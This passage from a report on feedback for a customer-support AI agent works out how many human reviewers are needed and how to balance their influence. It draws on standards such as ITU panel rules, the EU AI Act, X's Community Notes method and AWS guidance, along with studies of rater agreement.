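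MultiPref collected four labels per comparison, which appears to be more than usual. For its training data, *ResponseRank* picked one of the four at random to "simulate typical RLHF data collection". It also ignored ties, the 26% of labels that rated both replies equally good.

### Where disclosure stopped

Chalkidis examined public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He graded each family from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete) on each of ten questions, including how the company hired, selected and prepared its reviewers. Only GPT, Claude and Llama had detailed answers in their early documents, and later documents for all three contained much less information or none.

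InstructGPT is the most recent GPT model with published information about its reviewers. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says that outside companies engage and manage the workers, but not how many workers there are. In its first Gemini report, Google mentions considering diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", which may not include preference data. Chalkidis found nothing about the selection of reviewers for Gemma or Qwen.

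He puts the early pools at 30 to 40 people. That range fits InstructGPT's pool and Anthropic's regular workers, but it leaves out Anthropic's general workers, who mostly tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the worse of two replies.

Companies disclosed less about their reviewers even as they collected more data. The 2022 projects used roughly 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons, while some later ones used millions. Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides commercial secrecy. Companies may have had nothing new to report about human feedback, or may have shifted their attention to reasoning and other capabilities. They also rely increasingly on model-generated feedback and training data. The most recent documents often don't explain whether or how the companies used human feedback.

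A missing headcount is therefore not evidence of a small pool. Chalkidis cites journalists' reports since 2023 that labelling work is outsourced around the world, mainly to poorer countries. The companies' documents don't acknowledge this work. His grades are one person's assessment, and he last updated the survey in September 2025, so it doesn't cover later disclosures. The best-documented commercial pools are also the oldest, so the support company would be relying on a staffing decision from 2022 if it copied OpenAI's pool of 40.

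### Minimum panels for judging video

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets minimum numbers of people for tests of picture quality, in which observers rate video clips and researchers average the ratings. Recommendation BT.500 calls for at least 15 observers. Researchers may use fewer in an exploratory study, but should then describe it as informal. The 2008 edition of Recommendation P.910 sets an absolute minimum of four and a general minimum of 15, and states that there is rarely any point in using more than 40. P.913, which also covers tests outside the laboratory, raises the minimum to 24 people in a controlled environment and 35 in a public one.

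In a typical test, every observer rates every clip, so 15 observers means 15 people in the pool and 15 labels per item. If the support company used such a panel for a yes-or-no question that divides customers evenly, the standard error for a single reply would be about 13 percentage points. Over many replies, the error from reviewers' stable differences would be about 4 points if ρ were 0.1 and 6 points if it were 0.24. That could be precise enough for a general question about tone, provided the 15 people were a random sample of customers.

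However, the ITU's numbers may be too low for matters of taste. People with normal sight notice many of the same defects in a picture, and researchers test observers' eyesight and colour vision beforehand, but no comparable test could ensure that two customers feel the same way about an apology.

Two of the ITU's other rules are easier to apply to the support company. P.910 excludes people who assess picture quality as part of their job, because the panel should represent ordinary viewers. By the same reasoning, the company's support lead shouldn't sit on a panel that represents customers. The company could also follow BT.500 and label results from a smaller panel as informal, so that nobody mistakes five employees' views for a measurement of customer opinion.

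### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires at least two people to check a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera feed to a database, before an organisation acts on it. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must verify and confirm the match separately. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, after amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it from August 2026.

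The second person is there to catch the first one's mistakes. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because they had the same training, the figure rises to 2.8%. So it matters that the two people check separately, since a second checker who only looks over the first one's conclusion adds much less protection.

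The same reasoning applies when an agent is about to learn a fact. Before the support company's agent adopts a new refund deadline, a second employee could check it against the policy. Two approvals are less useful for a question of taste. Suppose 40% of employees would approve a rule against apologies, and 60% would approve a rule requiring them. With two randomly chosen approvers, the first rule has a 16% chance of passing and the second only 36%. Requiring two approvals makes rules harder to adopt, even one that most employees want, and the company learns nothing about its customers from it.

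Article 10 of the Act sets no minimum number of reviewers. It requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and has suitable statistical properties for the people the system is intended to be used on. The article also covers how providers label data and look for bias, so the choice of reviewers could matter to compliance. But a dataset can represent a varied group of people even if its reviewers don't. The support company could collect emails from every kind of customer and still have one employee judge all the replies.

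An agent that answers emails about parcels would probably not count as high-risk, so these duties are unlikely to apply to the support company. Article 10 has the same postponed start date as Article 14(5) for biometric identification and the other uses on the Act's high-risk list.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, contributors write notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. A note needs at least five ratings before it can qualify for display. It also needs support from people who have tended to disagree with each other in their past ratings.

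X has published the method. In its basic form, the software predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. If the people who like a note mostly share its viewpoint, the last term accounts for their support, and the note's own helpfulness score rises little. If people with opposing viewpoints like it, the last term can't explain their support, so the helpfulness score rises more.

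The support company could apply this idea to proposed lessons for its agent. Suppose 90 raters usually favour plain drafts and 10 usually favour apologies. The last column uses a simplified version of X's calculation that gives the two viewpoints equal weight.

| Proposed lesson | Approval among the 90 | Approval among the 10 | Overall approval | Approval with equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
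| Never apologise | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Put the new delivery date first | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first lesson wins a simple vote, but the second has broader support. Recruiting more people who favour plain drafts would raise the first lesson's overall approval without changing its score in the last column. That score also wouldn't change if one side rated more often.

The support company couldn't get this protection just by adopting the minimum of five ratings. The software estimates people's viewpoints using many people who have rated some of the same items, and the company has only one reviewer per email. The basic method also places people along a single line. If that line reflected tastes in apologies, the method could miss a disagreement between customers who can phone and those who can't.

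X designed the rule for a setting where doing nothing is acceptable, since a post can appear without a note. A support agent has to reply, so the company would still need a default for questions on which the two sides never agree. The rule is better suited to deciding which lessons should apply to everyone than to choosing between two replies.

### Minimums in product guidance

Relativity makes software that legal teams use to sort large collections of documents. Reviewers mark documents as, for example, relevant or not relevant, and a model learns to rank the rest. Relativity's *Running Coverage Review* states that the software builds the model only after reviewers have marked at least five documents with the positive choice and five with the negative. This gives the model examples of both answers, but one person could mark all ten documents.

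The guide also recommends that no more than 150 reviewers work at the same time, presumably to keep the software running smoothly, though companies can add more than 150 in total. The guide sets no minimum number of reviewers.

Its terms could mislead a company that wants to know whether its reviewers are representative. "Coverage Review" selects documents, not people. It chooses the documents the model is least sure about, with 45% ranked just above the midpoint of 50, 45% just below it, and 10% exactly on it. "Active Reviewers" means everyone an administrator has added to the project, including people who have not yet marked a document. If the support company used the same definition, its screen could show 25 active reviewers even if the lead did all the work. She would also decide the cases that train the model most, since the software puts those first.

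Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives advice more specific to AI agents. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* describes four channels of feedback as the "minimum viable design":

- automated measures of quality
- explicit feedback, such as ratings and comments
- behaviour, such as abandoning a task or asking for a human
- business results, such as how long a problem takes to resolve

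The reasoning is that each channel catches failures that the others miss. For example, customers might thank the agent for a refund that never arrives, and their repeat enquiries could reveal the failure. But the guide sets no minimum number of people for any channel, so one persistent user could supply all the explicit feedback.

AWS recommends linking feedback to the agent version that produced the reply, and comparing results before and after each change. It warns that teams skip this comparison more often than any other step. It also suggests indexing stored feedback by agent, type and date. If the company added a code for each reviewer, it could also see whether 50 complaints about apologies came from 50 people or one.

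## Setting a minimum coverage standard

No published minimum fits the support company, but the company can work out its own by using the steps in the table, each of which has a starting number. A derived number is calculated from the company's own choices, using the statistics of small panels. A borrowed number comes from practice in another setting. A judgement is a reasonable starting point that no study has tested, so a company with good reasons could choose differently.

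| Step | Starting number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name the target population and the reviewers' role | One of each for every kind of judgement | Judgement |
| Count a reviewer as active | 40 labels on a task type in the past three months | Labels derived, period a judgement |
| Run a pilot | 50 items that everyone judges, with at least 12 people if possible | Borrowed |
| Set the tolerable error | 0.1 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points | Judgement |
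| Compute the floor | ρ / (target error)², which is 10 if ρ is 0.1 | Derived |
| Cap each person's share | 20% of labels, or an equal share if there are fewer than five reviewers | Judgement |
| Cover each task type | The full floor for matters of taste, two people for facts | Derived for taste, borrowed for facts |
| Cover each affected group | Three members | Derived |
| Keep some overlap | 20 items a quarter that everyone judges | Judgement |
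| Test on held-out reviewers | 10 people, or 100 customers who judge one item each | Derived |
| Log each change | Every label and every lesson | Judgement |

### Whose judgement the feedback stands for

The company has to name the target population before it counts reviewers, because the minimum number for a team of eight is different from the minimum for thousands of customers. It should do so separately for each kind of judgement. Feedback on refund deadlines should match the written policy, feedback on apologies should match what customers want, and the managers may prefer to decide on greetings themselves.

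The question on the reviewers' screen should match that choice. Coyne suggests "Which best fits company policy?" for reviewers who apply the designers' judgement, and a question about what most people would think for reviewers who report on a community. If the question is only which reply is more helpful, reviewers have to guess whether to apply the policy, the customers' taste or their own. Coyne suspects that vague instructions explain some of the low agreement in published projects. If so, a clearer question could reduce ρ, and therefore the floor, at almost no cost.

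Some developers would consider a panel unnecessary. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator", and suggests a customer service director for support automation. A single expert avoids conflicting labels and long debates. According to the guide, large organisations, or products used in several cultures, may need more people. It offers no data, but the advice makes sense for anything a company may decide for itself. Coyne adds that using a single expert keeps responsibility for any harm clearly with the company, whereas a panel can blur it.

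A coverage standard should therefore allow a minimum of one reviewer if the company has named that person as the owner and written down what they may decide. The support company's lead has no such authority. She sets the tone because she reviews the most emails. The managers could give her the authority, but they should not then claim that customers chose the tone. Coyne warns that a company can appear to defer to independent reviewers while keeping control of the result, which hides who is responsible.

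### Who counts as active

The company's review tool lists eight people, but three of them have judged nothing in the past three months. To count as active, a reviewer should have given enough labels for their standard to be clear. After m labels on one question, a reviewer has supplied this share of the information they can ever supply about the population's view:

share = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 80% threshold is a judgement. If ρ is 0.1, the share reaches 80% after 36 labels, rounded up to 40 in the table. If ρ is 0.3, ten labels are enough. If ρ is 0.02, it takes 196 labels, but reviewers then differ so little that the company needs very few of them.

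The three-month period is also a judgement. A longer period would count people who left before the refund policy changed, while a shorter one might exclude reviewers who took a holiday. The company should count activity separately for each task type, because 40 labels on late parcels are little evidence of how someone would handle a refund.

### Running the pilot

In the pilot, every reviewer judges the same items. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of automated judges for synthetic speech, is a useful model. Three professional linguists rated 50 samples, reviewed their disagreements together, and refined the guidelines before the main study. The paper calls three raters the practical minimum for a stable estimate of Krippendorff's alpha. But three people are too few to estimate ρ.

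Suppose the company's eight reviewers each compare the same 50 pairs of drafts, and their rates of choosing the shorter draft have a variance of 0.030. About 0.005 of that is noise from using only 50 pairs, which leaves 0.025. The total variance of an evenly split yes-or-no label is 0.25, so ρ is 0.025/0.25, or 0.1.

That estimate is rough. If reviewers' leanings roughly follow a bell curve, a pilot that gives a ρ of 0.1 is compatible with these true values:

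| Reviewers in the pilot | 95% range for ρ | Floor for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04 to 0.34 | 4 to 35 |
| 12 | 0.04 to 0.26 | 5 to 27 |
| 30 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 6 to 18 |

Adding more pairs would barely narrow these ranges, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few reviewers. The company can start with the central estimate and recalculate as more reviewers join. If a mistake would have serious consequences, it should use the upper end of the range.

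The starting figure of 12 people comes from *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words. It recommends collecting ratings from 12 people, measuring how well they agree, and then using a standard formula to decide whether to recruit more:

n = 0.8(1 − r) / (0.2r)

Here r is the typical correlation between two people's ratings, and n is the number of people needed for their average rating to have a reliability of 0.8. With a reliability of 1, another similar panel would produce the same pattern of averages. According to the guide, r will probably be at least 0.2 for ratings on a scale, and 10 to 20 people are usually enough. An r of 0.2 gives n = 16.

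This formula serves a different purpose from the floor. A correlation shows whether people rank the items in the same order, regardless of whether one person is stricter than another. The support company could use the formula to decide how many people should score each reply, but it needs ρ to find out how far the panel's average is too strict or too lenient.

Reviewers should make their judgements before they see any others, including automated scores. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* explains that grading first prevents anchoring, where an earlier score influences the reviewer's own. But people then struggle to reduce a long reply and complicated criteria to one number. The page also cites 2024 work by Shankar and colleagues on criteria drift, in which people change their criteria as they grade. The company can reduce both problems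 by asking narrow questions and, once the guidelines stop changing, repeating the pilot with 50 new pairs.

A panel of customers should skip the discussion stage, because training them to agree would remove the differences the company wants to measure.

### When experts are scarce

Experts can disagree, so a company in a specialised field shouldn't assume that two or three are enough, even if it can't find ten qualified people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, for a total of 8,640 ratings.

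The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. Only 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from inconsistency. They disagreed more about replies that might support suicidal thoughts or self-harm than about replies on ADHD, and they disagreed just as much about replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

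Some of the disagreement was very consistent. On whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, and explained in an interview that they gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The published counts imply that about 80% of the variation in these two psychiatrists' scores came from the steady gap between them. They were the furthest apart of the three psychiatrists, so ρ would probably be lower for a larger panel, but it could still be well above 0.1.

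According to the word-rating guide's formula, averaging the ratings of about 11 similar psychiatrists would give a reliability of 0.8 across all the qualities, but reaching 0.8 on the score for the chatbot's limits would take about 42. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would help, because an average of incompatible clinical approaches may not match any sensible approach. They conclude that larger pools can't resolve the disagreement. That is true of the clinical values behind it, but a company can settle part of the disagreement by setting policy, such as whether the chatbot must say that it is an AI. Once a named owner has made that decision, one or two people can check whether each reply complies.

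Experts in the same field can also agree well. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated chatbot conversations using structured criteria reached an agreement of about 0.77. Jafari and colleagues studied different tasks, scales and people, so the criteria may not explain all of the gap. A company that borrowed ρ from either study could badly misjudge how well its own experts agree.

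If only three experts are available, the company should record each expert's judgement separately, have the owner decide policy questions, and avoid describing the result as a professional consensus.

### Calculating the floor

The support company has five active reviewers, but their effective number is only 2.5 because the lead gives 60% of the labels. With ρ at 0.1 and a target error of 0.1, the floor is ten effective reviewers. The panel's expected error is 0.2 (about 10 percentage points), twice the target.

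The table shows the same calculation for other values of ρ, and for an agent that only has to suit the eight people on the company's list.

| ρ | Floor for a large population | Error with current shares | Floor for a team of eight | Error with current shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.35 | 7 | 0.29 |

If ρ is 0.02, the existing panel meets the target for either population. The reviewers differ so little that the lead's dominance only slightly affects the average. If ρ is 0.3, the company needs 30 reviewers if the population is large, or nearly everyone if it is a team of eight.

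For a team of eight with ρ at 0.1, the company already has the five reviewers it needs, but they contribute too unequally. If all five contributed equally, the error would fall from 0.17 to 0.09, and the panel would pass without new reviewers. For a large population, equal contributions would reduce the error only to 0.14, so the company would still need five more reviewers.

If the target population is the company's customers, those five shouldn't be employees, because adding staff would bring the total to ten without showing what customers want. The company would need ten customers as reviewers, and its employees could then focus on facts and policy.

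The company should also calculate ρ for the question that matters most, because a panel large enough to decide how long replies should be can be too small to decide whether they should apologise. The pilot gave a ρ of 0.1 for the choice between shorter and longer drafts, but the five employees' rates on apologies gave about 0.24, which raises the floor to 24 reviewers.

The company could use ten reviewers without collecting more labels, since each could give 100 of the 1,000 it already collects. The expected error would then be 0.104, so meeting the target strictly would require an eleventh reviewer.

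The target of 5 points suits a choice such as tone, where a small error does little harm. Ranking several close competitors for the public may take far more people. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared speech systems in Indian languages and found that the ranking closely matched the full study's after about 100 raters with seven systems and 200 with five.

The shorter list needed more people because the study's threshold was a rank correlation of 0.95. With five systems, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.90, so only a perfect order passes. With seven, the same swap lowers it only to 0.96, which still passes. The support company could use 100 to 200 people as a rough guide if it wanted the public to rank several agents, but it wouldn't need that many to choose between two styles of email.

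### Shares, task types and groups

The effective number of reviewers should meet the floor, but the company also needs to cap each person's share of the labels. Suppose one person gives 30% of the labels and fifty others give 1.4% each. The effective number is ten, yet that one person could decide the vote whenever the others were split. A cap of 20% makes this less likely, though the exact figure is a judgement.

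To apply the cap, the company could delete some of the lead's labels or give each one less weight in training. Weighting each of her 600 labels at one-sixth would give her the same influence as a colleague with 100, while keeping all 600 emails in the training data. If the agent learns from written lessons, the cap should apply to lessons instead, because one short comment can affect more replies than hundreds of labels.

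The company should check the effective number of reviewers for each task type. The overall figure is 2.5, but only one person reviews refunds. Refund deadlines are facts, so two people who separately check them against the policy should be enough, as in the European Union's rule for confirming a biometric match. How the agent tells someone they won't get a refund is a matter of taste, so it needs the full minimum number of reviewers.

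Affected groups need similar attention, and recruiting directly from a small group takes far fewer people than waiting for a random panel to include its members. With ρ at 0.1, three members would estimate the group's own view with an error of about 0.18, or 9 points, which is small enough to detect a large problem but not a small one. When the company calculates the average view of all customers, it should weight these three people by the group's share of customers so that deliberate recruitment doesn't distort the result.

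If the company applied a quota to every task, it could put representation above competence. Belonging to a group doesn't qualify anyone to check a refund deadline, but it is part of what qualifies someone to judge questions of preference. A customer who reads English as a second language is a better judge than the lead of whether a clipped reply feels rude to people like them. Coyne argues similarly that people in a particular situation may notice risks of harm that outsiders miss, so a varied panel can help even when a question has a right answer. Everyone should still receive the same briefing and the same checks for careless answers.

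### Checks after the pilot

Reviewers may start to label differently after they qualify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. The support company could do both by having every reviewer label the same 20 items each quarter. With ten reviewers, that would use 200 of the 1,000 labels and leave 800 for new emails. Some of the items should come from earlier quarters, so that the company can tell a change in the reviewers from a change in the emails.

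These comparisons require each reviewer to keep the same code from one quarter to the next. Pandita and colleagues report that standard evaluations usually collect three to five labels per item and lack such lasting codes, so it is impossible to track individual reviewers across items.

Having the lead check other people's labels would be a poor way to find careless reviewers. Liu and colleagues estimate that when preferences are unclear, an expert may need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per reviewer to identify careless work reliably. They point out that a company with enough experts for this could ask them to do the labelling. They recommend testing whether reviewers give the same answer to repeated items instead.

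Their model shows why this works better. Suppose customers split 70 to 30 on each pair of drafts, and the expert's choices follow the same split. Compare a careful reviewer with a careless one who guesses on a fifth of the items, and assume that even careful people contradict themselves 5% of the time.

| Check | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the expert | 58% | 56% |
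| Gives the same answer twice | 95% | 86% |

The expert's check barely separates the two reviewers, because even careful people often disagree about close choices. Repeated items separate them much more clearly.

To check whether reviewers agree only because the lead trained them, the company could compare how often her trainees agree with one another and how often they agree with people she hasn't trained. If the figures were 85% and 60%, her training would be a likely explanation for the difference.

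A held-out test can also miss a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that if working conditions have biased a whole pool of reviewers, new labels from that pool will contain the same bias. For tone, the held-out reviewers should be customers whom neither the lead nor the review tool has influenced. The company should also record each reviewer's workload, breaks and recent tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data usually lacks this information, and without it nobody can test whether conditions affected the labels.

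Before each release, held-out reviewers should compare replies from the old and new agents without knowing which is which. The same formula gives the size of this panel. With ρ at 0.1, ten people who each judge many pairs would give an error of about 5 points, and so would 100 customers who each judge one pair. The company may find 100 brief answers easier to get than ten long sessions. It should hold back the release if the panel clearly prefers the old agent, and investigate if one group within the panel clearly prefers it, even when the overall result is good.

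Geva and colleagues recommend keeping training and test reviewers separate and testing on new reviewers during data collection. An early test would let the support company recruit more reviewers before spending its whole budget on the lead's labels.

If an automated judge grades the agent, the company should compare its scores with each reviewer's separately. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how chatbots respond to mental health crises, the automated judge's apparent bias changed depending on which human expert the researchers compared it with. A judge could appear neutral when compared with the lead reviewer but too harsh when compared with the other reviewers.

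### A record that makes changes reversible

For each lesson or training run, the company should record who supplied the feedback, who approved it, which version of the agent it was about, and which version first included the change.

AWS recommends tracking each improvement from the original problem onwards and linking it to the feedback that prompted it. If customers later complained that the agent had become cold, the company could use this record to find the lesson about apologies, see that it came from one person, and remove it.

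To undo a change to the model's weights, the company would need to keep the earlier model, all the labels and each reviewer's code, so that it could retrain without one person's feedback. It could also retrain this way to test each reviewer's influence. If leaving out the lead's labels changed a third of the agent's replies, but leaving out anyone else's changed very few, her influence would still be too great, even if the shares looked acceptable.

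### What to do below the floor

A company with too few reviewers can still use their feedback, but it should limit what the feedback can change. The right limit depends on the kind of feedback:

- If a comment is about taste, the agent can apply it only for the person who made it. When the agent drafts emails for the lead to send herself, it can leave out apologies, and her colleagues' drafts stay as they are.
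- If a comment would change how the agent treats everyone, the company can hold it as a proposal until a second reviewer has looked at it.
- If a comment corrects a fact, such as the refund deadline, the company can adopt it after someone has checked it against the policy.
- If the system retrains itself on pooled labels and can't separate one person's feedback from another's, the company should pause the loop until it has enough reviewers.

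A second reviewer is useful only if that person can change the outcome. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, sets a similar condition for people who review automated decisions. Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* states that this review can't be tokenistic, and that reviewers should assess a decision before it takes effect and be able to influence it. The guidance covers decisions about individuals, not lessons for a support agent, but the same principle applies. The second reviewer should see the customer's email and both possible replies before learning what the first reviewer chose.

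Two reviewers are still well below the minimum for matters of taste. With ρ at 0.1, their expected error is 0.22, or 11 points. A second reviewer can catch a careless or badly worded proposal, but the company should treat any approved change of tone as temporary until the full panel has judged it.

Waiting for more reviewers could delay an urgent fix. AWS recommends reviewing serious reports immediately, such as a report that an agent did something dangerous, and leaving less serious feedback for a regular batch. The support company could let any reviewer stop a harmful behaviour at once but require the normal process before a new behaviour becomes permanent. If the agent started sending refunds to the wrong accounts, one employee could switch off its refund tool. That change should expire after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless the company confirms it, because customers who are owed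 money would suffer if the tool stayed off. The lead's dislike of apologies isn't urgent, so waiting a month for ten customers' opinions would do little harm.

### Stricter tiers for higher stakes

The company doesn't need the same precision for every change. The target errors in this table are judgements, and the floors follow from them.

| Change | Target error | Floor if ρ is 0.1 | Floor if ρ is 0.3 | Extra conditions |
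|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects only the person who asked for it | None | 1 | 1 | The agent can't retrieve it for anyone else |
| Affects colleagues and is easy to undo | 0.2 | 3 | 8 | A log entry and a review date |
| Affects the tone of emails to all customers | 0.1 | 10 | 30 | A held-out test before release |
| Could seriously harm a customer | 0.05 | 40 | 120 | Separate results for each affected group, and a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |

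Singapore's guidance on AI agents supports the last condition. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, advises organisations to require human approval at significant points in an agent's work, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works. MDDI, the digital policy ministry, has said organisations should not allow such actions without human review. Neither sets a number of reviewers, and both cover what an agent does rather than how it learns. But a lesson an agent learns about when to refuse a refund can affect thousands of decisions, so it makes sense to require approval for the lesson as well as for the most serious individual cases.

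Few companies will find 40 suitable reviewers for rare, serious emails, such as those from customers who mention suicide. Forty randomly chosen customers wouldn't be qualified to decide how the agent should reply, and even qualified people can differ widely, as Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists did. The support company should keep these emails out of the calibration loop. A named owner, with clinical advice, can write a fixed rule for handing the conversation to a trained person, and reviewers can check whether the agent follows it.
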